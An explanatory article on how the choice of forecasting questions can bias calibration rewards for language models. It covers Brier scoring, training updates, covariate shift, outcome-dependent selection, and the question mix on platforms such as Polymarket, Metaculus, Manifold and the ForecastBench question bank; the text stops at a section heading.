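# How the choice of forecasting questions can bias a calibration reward

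## How resolved forecasts become a calibration reward

A calibration reward is a training signal for language models. The model receives a question about an event, such as whether two governments will sign a ceasefire by a given date, and answers with a probability. Once the outcome is known, a formula scores the probability against it, and training makes better-scoring answers more likely. Developers hope to get a model whose 70% forecasts come true about 70% of the time. They choose which events to ask about, and that choice may bias what the model learns.

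### Calibration and the Brier score

Calibration means agreement between stated probabilities and frequencies: of the events to which a calibrated forecaster gives 70%, about 70% happen. No single forecast can have this property. Xu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, note that a forecast of 0.7 is calibrated only in aggregate, and that even under perfect calibration about 30% of the events with that forecast resolve No. (A question resolves when somebody settles its outcome under its stated criteria.)

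The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error, or ECE. Researchers sort the forecasts into bins, commonly ten, and calculate the gap in each bin between the average forecast and the share of events that happened. They then average the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the forecasts. Suppose a model gives a 20% chance to each of 60 events, of which 15 happen, and an 80% chance to each of 40 events, of which 28 happen. The gaps are 5 and 10 percentage points, and the ECE is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.07.

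ECE describes a whole batch of forecasts, but training needs a score for each one. The most common choice is the Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. It is the squared difference (p − y)² between the forecast probability p and the outcome y, where y is 1 for Yes and 0 for No, so lower scores are better. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it does not, while a forecast of 50% scores 0.25 either way.

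The Brier score has a property that makes it suitable as a reward. Let q be the true probability of the event, given what the forecaster has been able to find out. The expected score of a forecast p is then

E[(p − y)²] = q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p²

= p² − 2pq + q

= (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The term q(1 − q) comes from the event's own uncertainty, and no forecast can change it. The term (p − q)² is zero when p equals q and positive otherwise, so a forecaster who wants the lowest expected score has to report the true probability. A scoring rule is proper if reporting the true probability gives the best expected score, and strictly proper if no other report does as well. This score is strictly proper, and so is the logarithmic score, which is the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. Plain accuracy is not strictly proper, because it depends only on which side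 of 50% a forecast falls on, so 51% and 99% earn the same. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) warns against using accuracy as a main metric for this reason.

### One training step

Turtel, Franklin and colleagues described an early version of the method in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (May 2025). They trained a 14-billion-parameter model on 10,000 yes/no questions from Polymarket, a prediction market where people trade contracts on future events. In a second set of experiments, they added 100,000 questions written by software.

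A training step begins with a question that was resolved after the model's training data ends, so the answer isn't in that data and nobody has to wait for it. Turtel and colleagues picked a random date between each question's opening and its scheduled close, and gave the model only news headlines from before that date. The model wrote out its reasoning and ended with a probability. It answered each question several times (four times in the runs that compared answers within a group), and the answers differed because a language model's output is partly random. Each answer received the reward −(p − y)², which is the negative of the Brier score, so higher is better. An answer with no readable probability received −1, the lowest possible reward.

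Suppose the four forecasts are 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.7, and the event happens. The rewards are −0.64, −0.36, −0.16 and −0.09, with an average of about −0.31. The forecasts of 0.6 and 0.7 scored above average, so the update makes the reasoning behind them more likely and the reasoning behind 0.2 and 0.4 less likely. If the event had not happened, the update would have done the opposite.

A single training step can therefore push a model toward a worse forecast. Levy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, gives the example of forecasting whether a fair die will show a six. The right forecast is 1/6. If a six comes up, that forecast scores −0.69, while a reckless forecast of 100% scores a perfect 0. The right forecast does better over many rolls, averaging −0.14 against −0.83, but the learning signal is noisy. In Levy's runs on resolved questions, the models ended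 up answering 50% to everything, though Levy later conceded that a flaw in the update rule weakens those results.

Turtel and colleagues had already changed the detail behind this flaw. The standard algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), subtracts the group's average reward and then divides by the spread of rewards within the group. That division shrinks the large penalties for confident mistakes, but a proper scoring rule encourages honest forecasts only if the update preserves the relative sizes of its rewards. With the division and no other safeguards, 39.3% of the model's forecasts fell below 10% or above 90%, many of them at exactly 0 or 1. Without it, the share was 7.9%. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) have since shown mathematically in *AlphaBet* that the division can move training's target away from the true probability, including for questions with more than two possible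 answers.

Turtel and colleagues also showed the model each question only once, in date order. On a second pass, the model has already learned the outcomes and overfits badly. On 1,265 later questions, the untrained model had an ECE of 0.089, compared with 0.062 for a seven-run ensemble of the trained model.

The method has since spread:

- Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, carried it over to questions without a fixed list of answers. The model names an answer and a probability q that it is right, and the Brier part of the reward is 1 − (1 − q)² for a right answer and −q² for a wrong one.
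- Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FutureWorld*, run the loop live. Every evening the model forecasts a batch of events due the next day, and the following evening the system collects the outcomes and updates the model.
- In the work of Ye and colleagues, the model searches for its own evidence and forecasts the same event on several dates.
- Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, trained one model with five different proper scoring rules. In theory all five have the same best answer. The trained models' ECE nevertheless ranged from 0.043 to 0.095, mostly on a single run per rule.

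### The case for scoring against outcomes

Most ways of rewarding a language model on open questions rely on a human rater or a second model to judge how good the answer is. If a rater thinks a ceasefire is close, forecasts of a ceasefire score well.

With a calibration reward, the designers' beliefs about the answer cannot affect the score, because no human grades it. Even if everyone at a laboratory is convinced that the ceasefire is coming, when the date passes without a signature, a forecast of 90% earns −0.81 and a forecast of 10% earns −0.01. As the algebra above shows, the best report on any given question is the true probability, whatever anyone hoped for. *Future-as-Label* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) contrasts a judge model, which re-examines the information the forecaster already had and can pass on its own biases, with an outcome, which provides evidence that did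 not exist when the model made its forecast.

In *Future-as-Label*, a separate language model determines what happened by reading later news. It never sees the forecasts, so the forecaster cannot sway it with a persuasive argument, but it can make mistakes. If 5% of outcomes are flipped at random, the forecast with the highest expected reward for an event that is certain to happen drops from 100% to 95%. Paleka and colleagues cite error rates of 1–5% for one automated resolver. Random errors of that size pull forecasts slightly towards the middle without favouring anyone's opinion. A resolver biased towards No when press coverage is thin would be worse, because the forecaster could learn that bias.

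Outcomes are free of opinion but noisy, so some researchers prefer another target. Levy's more successful runs used Polymarket prices instead. A price of 17 cents gives the model much more information per question than a No. But prices also reflect traders' opinions, and Xu and colleagues note that a price can include the effects of herding and participants' errors.

### What the designers still decide

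In Ye and colleagues' training objective, simplified here to leave out repeated forecast dates, the model maximises the average of S(p, Y) over questions Q drawn from a distribution D. S is the scoring rule, p the model's forecast and Y the outcome. Each question comes with a fixed set of possible answers and a criterion for telling which of them occurred. Y depends on what happens in the world, but the designers choose the scoring rule, the questions, their possible answers, the criteria and D, which includes how much each kind of question counts.

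The first choice is which topics to ask about. Han and colleagues draw their questions from 72 websites and use a language model to remove any that do not concern a "meaningful real-world outcome", so the selection depends partly on how someone defined that phrase.

A question's wording can largely determine how it resolves. One question in the August 2026 data of Turtel and colleagues is whether an India–Russia summit will confirm a new payment mechanism outside the SWIFT network. It resolves Yes only if the system is ready for use or already running, so a system still under discussion does not count. A more loosely worded question about the same summit would have been more likely to resolve Yes.

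Thresholds work the same way. Another of their questions is whether the March 2026 report will show that US consumer prices rose at least 4.0% over the year. A lower threshold would make Yes more likely, even though nothing in the economy had changed.

Questions may allow a Yes or No answer, a choice from a short list, or free text. Chandak and colleagues ask who will be confirmed as Ukraine's prime minister and accept any name, but they remove questions with numerical answers, so their model isn't trained to forecast quantities. Time horizons also vary. Han and colleagues ask about the next day, while the August 2026 questions cover events 7 to 90 days ahead.

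Each question also has a source of resolution. For the question about the prime minister, it is the Ukrainian parliament's announcement, and for the one about the payment system, it is official releases from the Indian foreign ministry or the Kremlin. The choice of source also affects which questions stay in training. Over five days, Han and colleagues could not retrieve an outcome on time for 35.65% of their questions on average, and they dropped those from training.

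The least visible of these decisions is how much weight each kind of question gets in the average. Han and colleagues start with about 2,000 questions a day and keep 500, chosen to even out the subject areas, so a field with few events can count for nearly as much as a field with many. The Brier score also gives more weight to questions with base rates near 50%. A forecaster who always gives the correct base rate b scores b(1 − b) on average, which is 0.25 for coin tosses and 0.0475 for events with a 5% chance. Paleka and colleagues imagine a set with 50 questions of each kind. A forecaster who predicts the rare events perfectly but has no skill on the coin tosses averages 0.125. A forecaster who has no skill on the rare events but improves moderately on the coin tosses, from 0.25 to 0.15, averages about 0.10, which is better because lower Brier scores are better.

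Together these decisions determine figures that look like facts about the world. For example, 27.0% of the questions in the August 2026 training set resolve Yes. That rate reflects which events the question writers asked about and where they set the threshold for a Yes.

### Calibration is relative to a set of questions

Paleka and colleagues give an example in which the better-calibrated forecaster is less useful. A conclave of 100 cardinals will elect one of them pope, and a question set asks whether each cardinal will be chosen. One forecaster knows nothing about the candidates and gives each a 1% chance. Exactly one of the 100 becomes pope, so this forecaster is perfectly calibrated. A second forecaster follows church politics and gives 10% to each of five front-runners, including the eventual winner, and about 0.5% to each of the other 95. One of the five front-runners is elected, a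 rate of 20% rather than 10%, and none of the other 95 is. The second forecaster is therefore less well calibrated, even though only their forecasts help identify who is likely to win.

Part of this comes from looking at only one election. Five front-runners at 10% each have a combined 50% chance of winning, so the second forecaster's numbers could be exactly right over many conclaves. But the first forecaster would also be perfectly calibrated over many conclaves, despite knowing nothing.

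The Brier score does distinguish the two forecasters. Averaged over the 100 questions, it is 0.0099 for the forecaster who knows nothing and about 0.0085 for the one who picks out front-runners. Unlike a reward based on ECE alone, one based on the Brier score therefore favors discernment as well as calibration.

The same forecasts can also look well or badly calibrated depending on which cardinals the question set includes. Suppose the question writer had asked only about the five front-runners, as a journalist might. One question in five would resolve Yes, so the forecaster who says 1% every time would have a calibration error of 19 percentage points, compared with zero on all 100 cardinals. On a set with only the other 95, the error would be one point in the opposite direction.

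## When the choice of questions biases the reward and when it does not

Whether a set of questions biases a calibration reward depends on how each question enters the average that training optimizes. A lopsided set doesn't always cause bias. A model trained mostly on American politics may still learn the right probabilities for Japanese politics, while one trained on a carefully balanced mix of topics may learn forecasts that are six times too high.

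### The reward as an average over questions

The objective of Ye and colleagues averages the model's score over a question distribution D. For the Brier score, with forecast p and true probability q, the average is

E_D[(p − Y)²] = E_D[(p − q)²] + E_D[q(1 − q)].

The last term is the lowest loss that any forecaster could expect. Training can only reduce the term before it, in which each kind of question counts according to its share of D. Suppose D contains two topics, A with share w and B with share 1 − w. The loss above the optimum is then

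w × (average of (p − q)² on A) + (1 − w) × (average of (p − q)² on B).

Squared errors can't be negative, so a forecaster who reports the true probability on every question has the lowest possible loss, whatever weights w the designers choose. The weights only affect how much each error adds to the loss.

Ye and colleagues prove a version of this for any strictly proper score and any number of possible answers. They split the loss above the optimum into an information gap, which comes from failing to find available evidence, and a reporting gap, which comes from failing to turn the evidence the model found into the right probability. The two gaps sum to zero if and only if the forecast equals the true probability "almost surely", meaning with no exceptions other than on questions that D has zero probability of producing.

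The choice of D is therefore harmless if three conditions hold:

- Coverage: every kind of question in the target population appears in D. (The target population is the set of questions on which the designer wants the trained model to be calibrated.)
- Separate fitting: the model has enough capacity and enough data to get each kind of question right without making another kind worse.
- Shared information: whether an event becomes a question depends only on facts that the forecaster also has.

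### Kinds of question that never appear

If D gives no weight to a kind of question, bad forecasts on those questions do not lower the reward. Chandak and colleagues, for example, removed questions with numerical answers, so their reward did not depend on whether the model could forecast quantities.

Because the same weights produce all of the model's answers, training still changes its answers to such questions, and may improve them. Paleka and colleagues compare forecasting with image recognition, where models trained on a collection that heavily emphasized dog breeds still learned visual features that were useful elsewhere. In 2025 they saw little evidence that success on forecasting benchmarks carried over in the same way. Ye and colleagues have since reported that a model trained on Polymarket questions also improved on a separate benchmark, so some transfer does occur, though the reward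 does not guarantee it.

### One correction for two topics

A model can also forecast poorly on a kind of question that appears in training. Suppose its forecasts are 0.10 too high on every question about topic A and 0.10 too low on every question about topic B. Its loss exceeds the optimum by 0.10² = 0.0100 on each topic, and therefore by 0.0100 on any mix of the two.

Now suppose that the model can learn only one lesson, a common shift c that it adds to all its forecasts. The errors become 0.10 + c on topic A and −0.10 + c on topic B. If 90% of the training questions are about A, the loss above the optimum is

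0.9 × (0.10 + c)² + 0.1 × (−0.10 + c)²,

which is lowest at c = −0.08. The remaining errors are +0.02 on topic A and −0.18 on topic B. The training loss above the optimum falls from 0.0100 to 0.0036, which looks like a success. On an even mix of the two topics, however, it rises to 0.0164.

| Share of topic A in training | Best common shift | Loss above the optimum on the training mix | Loss above the optimum on an even mix |
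|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0.0100 | 0.0100 |
| 70% | −0.04 | 0.0084 | 0.0116 |
| 90% | −0.08 | 0.0036 | 0.0164 |
| 100% | −0.10 | 0 | 0.0200 |

As the training set becomes more one-sided, the model scores better in training but worse on an even mix of topics. In the last row, where topic B never appears, the model scores perfectly in training, but its error on topic B has doubled.

A calibration check on similar questions might not detect this. With a shift of −0.08, the errors on the training mix average 0.9 × 0.02 − 0.1 × 0.18 = 0. If each bin of forecasts contains the two topics in the same nine-to-one ratio, the ECE is also zero, even though every forecast is wrong. On an even mix of the two topics, the forecasts average 8 percentage points too low.

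If the model could learn a separate shift for each topic, it would learn −0.10 for A and +0.10 for B. Its loss above the optimum would then be zero on any mix, so the nine-to-one ratio would do no harm.

Statisticians call this mismatch covariate shift, in which the mix of inputs differs between training and use but the probability of each outcome given the input stays the same. Shimodaira (2000), in *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function*, worked out when it matters for models fitted by maximum likelihood. If the model can express the true relationship between inputs and outcomes, unweighted fitting is best given enough data. If it can't, the best weight for each observation is the ratio of its frequency in the population to its frequency in the sample. With moderate amounts of data, the best weights lie somewhere between equal weights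 and these ratios.

In the example, if the target population were split evenly between the two topics, the weights would be 0.5/0.9 ≈ 0.56 for topic A and 0.5/0.1 = 5 for topic B. The topics then count equally, and the best common shift is zero. Reweighting keeps topic B's forecasts from getting worse, but both topics keep their original errors because the model can still only apply the same shift to both.

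### Whether real training runs fit each topic separately

A language model can learn different shifts for different kinds of question, but there are reasons to doubt that current training gets every kind right. *Future Is Unevenly Distributed* (2025) tested several families of models on events from after their training data ended. Adding news articles made forecasts more accurate in some subject areas and less accurate in others, where the models gave too much weight to rumours or to the latest developments. A single lesson such as "trust the news more" would therefore improve forecasts on some topics and worsen them on others.

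Limited data is more likely than limited capacity to stop a model from learning a different correction for every topic, since a model with billions of parameters can in principle hold them all. The August 2026 training set of Turtel and colleagues has 7,076 questions, so a topic with a 1% share would have about 71. If 27% of those resolve Yes, as in the whole set, the yes-rate on that topic has a standard error of about 5 percentage points, and a 10-point error in the model's forecasts would be barely distinguishable from chance. Training also ran for only 200 steps with a batch size of 32, so it used at most 6,400 questions.

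Their results fit the idea that the models learned something general about the level of their forecasts. Shifting all the forecasts up or down together would change their level but not their ranking. The untrained model had an ECE of 0.110 on the test questions, and all five trained models had lower ECEs. The models' ability to rank questions improved much less. AUC, the chance that a random question that resolved Yes received a higher forecast than a random question that resolved No, rose from 0.725 before training to between 0.735 and 0.751 afterwards.

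After training, the models also gave low probabilities much more often. They may have learned to lower their forecasts on the right questions, or they may have learned that most questions resolve No. We can't tell which from the test set, because 28.5% of its questions resolved Yes, almost the same share as in the training set.

### Which skills the average rewards

The mix of easy and hard questions affects training in a similar way. In Paleka and colleagues' set, which is half coin tosses and half rare events, a forecaster with moderate skill at the coin tosses scores about 0.10, and one with perfect foresight of the rare events scores about 0.125 (lower is better). That ranking depends on the designers' choice of a 50–50 split. With 80 rare-event questions and 20 coin tosses, the ranking reverses even though neither forecaster's skill has changed: the expert on rare events would score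 0.05 and the other forecaster 0.068. The two tie when rare events make up about 68% of the set.

A model that starts from the base rate can gain less on rarer events. At a base rate of 1%, it gains only 0.0099 per question even with perfect foresight. A forecaster can gain slightly more, 0.01 per question, by learning to tell events with a 40% chance from events with a 60% chance.

The Brier score also treats errors of the same absolute size alike. Saying 5% when the true probability is 1% adds 0.0016 to the expected loss, and so does saying 54% when the true probability is 50%. An insurer would probably care far more about the error on the rare event, which overstates the risk fivefold.

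The mix of questions would not matter if the model could learn both skills completely. But when training stops early, the mix influences which skill the model learns first.

The choice of scoring rule has a comparable effect. Two of the rules that Turtel and colleagues tested belong to the beta family, in which a function w(q) sets how much an error counts at each probability. For small errors, the loss above the optimum is roughly ½w(q)(p − q)², so w(q) multiplies the weight that D already gives the question. Under Beta(8,8), a small error at 50% counts about 1,300 times as much as an equal error at 10%. Under Beta(2,8), a small error at 10% counts about 12 times as much as an equal error at 50%.

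The model trained with Beta(8,8) had an ECE of 0.095 on questions that mostly resolved No, compared with 0.045 for Beta(2,8). Each figure comes from a single training run, so chance may explain part of the gap. But if the models had learned the true probability on every question, none of these weights would have made a difference.

### Selection that depends on the outcome

More capacity and more data would help with all the problems described so far, but they don't help when an event's chance of becoming a question depends on whether the event happened.

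Suppose that 5% of a certain kind of event happen. Of those that happen, 80% become questions, and of those that don't, 10% do. (Questions written from news reports can have this pattern, because reporters write more about things that occurred.) Out of 1,000 possible events, 50 happen and produce 40 questions, while 950 don't happen and produce 95. The set therefore has 135 questions, of which 40 resolve Yes. In the form of Bayes' rule:

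P(yes | asked) = P(asked | yes) P(yes) / [P(asked | yes) P(yes) + P(asked | no) P(no)]

= 0.80 × 0.05 / (0.80 × 0.05 + 0.10 × 0.95)

= 0.040 / 0.135 ≈ 0.296.

If the forecaster cannot tell these events apart, a forecast of about 30% earns the highest expected reward, even though it is six times the true frequency. On the training questions, this forecast has an average Brier score of 0.209, against 0.269 for a forecast of 5%. On all 1,000 events, the 5% forecast does better, scoring 0.0475 against 0.108. Even forecasting 0% every time would score 0.05, so the forecast that training rewards most is less accurate than always ruling the event out.

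The size of the bias depends only on the ratio of the two selection rates. Selection multiplies the odds of a Yes by P(asked | yes) / P(asked | no), which is 8 in this example. A 1% chance then looks like 7.5%, a 20% chance like 67%, and a 50% chance like 89%. If the two rates were equal, the odds would stay the same, no matter how few events became questions.

More data would only help the model estimate the 30% more precisely. Nobody can detect the problem from the question set alone, because a yes-rate of 30% could come from events that happen 30% of the time, or from events that happen 5% of the time but are eight times as likely to become questions if they happened. Telling the two apart requires knowing about the events that never became questions.

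### What selection may depend on

The outcomes of events that nobody asked about are missing data, and training ignores the process that made them missing. *Inference and Missing Data* (Rubin, 1976) sets out when an analyst may do this. For likelihood-based and Bayesian methods, the data must be "missing at random", which means that, given the observed data, the chance that a value is missing doesn't depend on the value itself. The parameters of the process that causes the gaps must also be distinct from the ones the analyst wants to estimate. Rubin showed that these are the weakest general conditions under which ignoring the process always leads to correct inferences. Selection rates of 80% and 10% violate the first condition, because the chance that an outcome is missing depends on the outcome.

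Dawid, in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982), proved a related result about a forecaster who gives a probability each day for something that will be known the next day, such as rain. A critic picks some of the days for a test, using any rule that decides on each day from only what the forecaster knew when making that day's forecast. The critic could pick only days that follow a rainy day, for instance, or only days with a forecast near 30%. Dawid showed that a coherent forecaster must be certain that, as the number of selected days grows, the gap between the average forecast and the share of rainy days on those days will shrink to zero.

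The certainty is the forecaster's own, so the theorem doesn't show that real forecasters are calibrated. Dawid saw this certainty as a problem for the theory of coherence, since no realistic forecaster would be so sure. But if the forecaster's probabilities are the true ones, the gap does close, so a set made up entirely of sports questions would not make an ideal forecaster look miscalibrated.

The result fails if the critic is allowed to see the weather before choosing days. The critic can then pick only dry days, making the share of rainy days in the selection zero whatever the forecasts were.

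Dawid's condition concerns what the forecaster knows, so writing a question before the event is not enough to satisfy it. A journalist might cover trade negotiations in which 5% of proposed deals get signed. Her contacts tip her off in advance about 80% of the deals that go on to be signed and 10% of those that fall through, and she writes a question only after a tip. She doesn't know how any negotiation will end, but the arithmetic is the same as before, and about 30% of her questions resolve Yes. A model that reads only published headlines, which contain no trace of the tips, earns the highest reward by forecasting about 30% for the deals she asks about, even though it can't distinguish them from the others.

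If the tips also appeared in the headlines, the model could learn to correctly predict 30% when a headline includes one. But it would still get no training on deals without a tip, only about 1% of which get signed, so the coverage condition would fail for those deals.

The conclave example has the same structure. The question writer who asked only about the front-runners didn't know who would become pope, but knew church politics. The forecaster who gave every cardinal 1% didn't know church politics.

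Selection bias can also arise after a fair question has been written. Paleka and colleagues imagine a question from 2021 on whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. Someone who collects resolved questions in 2025 can include it only because the answer is No, since a Yes could not resolve until she turned 100 in 2026. The reward therefore favors a forecast of 0%, even though a forecaster in 2021 should have given her a real chance.

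### The objection that a proper score cannot be biased

One objection is that the Brier score is strictly proper, so the best report is always the true probability, whichever questions are chosen.

This is correct for any single question that the designer picks in advance and promises to score however it turns out. Training, however, adjusts one set of weights to lower an average, and a change that does so can make some forecasts worse, as the common shift did on topic B. The average may also leave out questions because of how they turned out, which breaks the promise to score every outcome.

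Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015), in *Forecaster's Dilemma*, showed the effect of such omissions in a simulation. Each observation was the sum of a part that the forecasters knew, with variance 1/3, and a part that nobody could know, with variance 2/3. The ideal forecaster reported the known part, and an "extremist" always added 2.5 to it. The researchers scored both by squared error, which is lowest on average when the forecaster reports the true expected value.

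Over 10,000 cases, the ideal forecaster had a mean squared error of 0.67, and the extremist, whose forecasts contained a deliberate error, had 6.96. When the researchers kept only the cases in which the observation exceeded 1.64, roughly the highest 5%, the extremist did better, with a mean squared error of 1.61 compared with 2.12 for the ideal forecaster.

This happens because very high observations depend a lot on luck. When the observation is 2, the ideal forecast averages 0.67, which is 1.33 too low. The extremist's forecast averages 3.17, which is closer because it is only 1.17 too high. The effect is stronger when the forecasters know less in advance.

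*Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) gives the example of a shop where people ask whether the forecast predicted such high demand only after strawberries sell out by midday. On those days, even calibrated forecasts look too low. Forecasters who know that people will check their forecasts only after extreme events have a reason to exaggerate the chance of such events. Training can produce the same exaggeration in a language model without any intent, because it reinforces whichever forecasts scored well on the questions in the set.

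The right answer to the journalist's questions is still 30%. In the proof by Ye and colleagues, the target is the probability of the outcome given the question, and the fact that somebody asked can be evidence. Whether the trained model is useful therefore depends on who asks it questions later. People often ask about a deal because they have heard that it is close, and for them 30% may be about right. But a trade ministry that reviews every pending negotiation once a month doesn't select deals this way. For the ministry, the same model would predict that about 30% of the deals will be signed, when the true figure is 5%.

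## Taking questions from forecasting platforms and data series

The quickest way to build a training set is to copy questions from forecasting platforms, where people have already written the questions, stated the criteria and recorded the outcomes. A developer can also create template questions by filling a fixed sentence with items from a database, for example asking whether each of 500 companies will have a higher share price in a month. Platform questions reflect the interests of the people who run and use the platform, while template questions reflect the developer's choice of database and sentence.

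### Who writes platform questions, and why

Polymarket and its rival Kalshi handle billions of dollars in bets each month and decide which markets to open. An article in the magazine Asterisk (2026) concludes that they open markets to serve bettors rather than to produce useful information. Its author is a competitor who runs a company that provides AI forecasts and was once chief technology officer of Metaculus, a forecasting site without betting.

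On Manifold, where people bet play money, any user can open a market. Paleka and colleagues point out that the site's help page emphasizes personal uses over news. Users can ask which book they will enjoy most, or bet that they will reach a personal goal while others bet against them for motivation. One user asked, "Will I lift weights today?" That user knew far more about the answer than a forecaster who sees only the text, and could also control the outcome. A model trained on such questions may learn how often the people who post them keep their promises, which is little help in predicting what anyone else will do.

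Other questions exist because an organization wants the answer. The US intelligence community ran some of the first crowd-forecasting tournaments to track risks such as military strikes. Good Judgment, a company that employs "superforecasters" (people with a strong record in forecasting tournaments), works for governments and businesses. According to its *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* (2026), most of its clients' questions have several possible answers or a range of numbers, so a training set of yes/no questions leaves out the form these clients usually want.

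Good Judgment also runs a public site, Good Judgment Open, where the choice of questions depends on what the press covers. According to its description, the site's year-long forecasting challenge *In the News 2026* will include questions about politics, business, technology, sports, entertainment and "anything else trending in the media".

Question writers need outcomes they can check, so they tend to choose things that somebody already counts or announces. Kalshi's weekly markets on the best AI model use the rankings of Arena, a website where people vote on the models' answers. Asterisk argues that experts don't regard those votes as a credible measure of quality, but Arena produces a clear winner every week, so the markets can resolve. A model trained on these markets would learn to forecast Arena's rankings, whether or not they identify the best AI.

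### What the questions are about

Karger, Bastani and colleagues (2025) give the most detailed counts by topic in *ForecastBench*, a test of AI forecasters. They used a language model to sort 2,027 questions from four platforms into eight topics and a category for everything else. Of the 914 Polymarket questions, 468 (51%) were about sports. On Metaculus, the largest topic was science and technology, with 172 of 722 questions (24%), and only 18 were about sports. On Manifold, 151 of 372 questions (41%) fitted none of the eight topics.

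These counts date from 2024, and they probably understate how personal Manifold's questions are, because Karger and colleagues preferred heavily traded questions. Paleka and colleagues report that in each month of the second half of 2024, more than half of the Manifold questions that resolved had fewer than 12 forecasters. They also describe Polymarket as disproportionately focused on cryptocurrency prices and sports.

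More recent figures measure dollars traded instead of the number of questions. Asterisk reports that sports account for roughly 90% of the dollars traded on Kalshi. On Polymarket, sports, cryptocurrency prices and elections together account for more than 80%. These shares don't give the makeup of a training set, because a reward that averages over questions weights each question equally. Bettors traded $288 million on a possible US government shutdown, but that market would count no more than one with a few thousand dollars in bets.

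In the same article, the author started with about 194,000 markets on Kalshi and Polymarket from January 2024 to early March 2026. Removing categories the author considered never useful left 13,500. With the help of AI tools, the author then judged 6,797 to be potentially useful, or 3.5% of the original number. Someone else might judge usefulness differently, but by this standard a random sample of 7,000 markets would contain only about 245 potentially useful ones.

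Even these useful markets cluster around already prominent stories. The largest group, with 2,821 markets, covers risks such as wars and bank failures. Health and climate have attracted much less betting. In 2021, Kalshi offered weekly markets on COVID-19 cases and vaccinations, but they averaged only $8,000 each in bets. A developer who relies on heavily traded markets will therefore have few questions about risks the public hasn't noticed yet, and the reward will hardly depend on whether the model can forecast them.

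Paleka and colleagues observe that prediction markets also overrepresent American politics, economics and sports. In Good Judgment Open's 2026 challenge, 50 questions have the tag "US Politics" and 51 have "Non-US Politics", so the United States gets about as many politics questions as all other countries combined. The tag "US Policy" covers 61 questions, some of which may also be tagged "US Politics".

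Asterisk counts 196 markets on tariffs alone, and finds that the Trump administration's changeable policies dominate the betting on policy and on whether leaders keep their word. A model could learn from these markets how often this administration carries out its tariff threats, but it would have much less evidence about how often other governments do.

### How often the answer is Yes

Platforms also differ in their yes-rate, the share of yes/no questions that resolve Yes. Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of Metaculus, estimated in July 2020 that about 30% of the site's yes/no questions had historically resolved Yes. Since 1 March, the share had been 54% overall and 62% in the site's pandemic section. These were rough counts, and Aguirre explained the higher share by saying that things were happening.

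A forecaster who had learned from earlier questions to start at 30% would have done badly that spring. Giving 30% to every question would have produced an average Brier score of 0.54 × 0.49 + 0.46 × 0.09 = 0.306, worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% every time. The counts don't show whether unlikely events had become more common or people had started asking about different things, such as rapidly rising case numbers. Either way, a model trained on the earlier questions would have had the same problem unless it could tell from the news that the old rate no longer applied.

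A more recent sample has a much lower yes-rate. In *The Corroboration Illusion*, Lu and Zhang (2026) took 500 resolved platform questions, two-thirds of them from Polymarket, from ForecastBench's rounds between July 2024 and August 2025. Of the 500, 15% had resolved Yes. Lu and Zhang kept only questions whose outcome plausibly depended on events in the news, so the 15% figure doesn't describe any platform as a whole.

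How people divide an event into questions can lower the yes-rate by itself. If a platform asks whether each of 20 teams will win a league, one question resolves Yes and 19 resolve No. The 100 questions about cardinals had a yes-rate of 1% for the same reason. Many platform questions are also close to settled when forecasters see them. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), an analysis of ForecastBench's data, reports that half of the platform questions have a market price within 5 percentage points of 0% or 100%. As with rare events, better forecasts on such questions barely change the Brier score.

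Collecting only resolved questions can raise or lower the share that resolve Yes. A question about whether Queen Elizabeth would reach her hundredth birthday could resolve early only as No, while one about whether Sudan will have a civil war before 2036 can resolve early only as Yes. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one earlier benchmark had resolved early. A developer can avoid the problem by keeping only questions that could have resolved to any of their possible answers by the time of collection.

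### The question bank behind ForecastBench

Karger and colleagues built ForecastBench to compare AI systems with human forecasters. They also publish the questions and outcomes, which they intend to be used for training language models as well as testing them. A calibration reward could therefore be computed on the benchmark's mix of questions.

The questions come from nine sources. Four are platforms: Manifold, Metaculus, Polymarket and the RAND Forecasting Initiative (RFI). The other five supply data for templates:

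- ACLED records protests, battles and other political violence around the world.
- DBnomics collects statistics from public institutions. ForecastBench uses it for temperatures at French weather stations.
- FRED is a collection of economic data series, including interest rates.
- Wikipedia supplies facts about vaccines, chess players and swimming records.
- Yahoo! Finance supplies share prices.

Every night, software adds new questions to a question bank and updates the outcomes. After Karger and colleagues removed invalid questions, the early bank contained 6,402:

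| Source | Arts and Recreation | Economics and Business | Environment and Energy | Healthcare and Biology | Politics and Governance | Science and Tech | Security and Defense | Sports | Other | All topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACLED | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3,220 | 0 | 0 | 3,220 |
| Polymarket | 65 | 154 | 7 | 3 | 188 | 15 | 12 | 468 | 2 | 914 |
| Metaculus | 10 | 55 | 37 | 71 | 128 | 172 | 109 | 18 | 122 | 722 |
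| Yahoo! Finance | 0 | 509 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 509 |
| Wikipedia | 0 | 0 | 0 | 215 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 137 | 75 | 428 |
| Manifold | 42 | 13 | 2 | 8 | 16 | 66 | 9 | 65 | 151 | 372 |
| FRED | 0 | 166 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 166 |
| DBnomics | 0 | 0 | 52 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 52 |
| RFI | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 5 | 3 | 0 | 6 | 19 |
| All sources | 117 | 899 | 98 | 297 | 335 | 259 | 3,353 | 688 | 356 | 6,402 |

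ACLED alone supplies 3,220 questions, half of the bank, because its templates produce a new question for each combination of country and type of event. The templates produce these questions whether or not a human writer would find them interesting.

### From the bank to a round of questions

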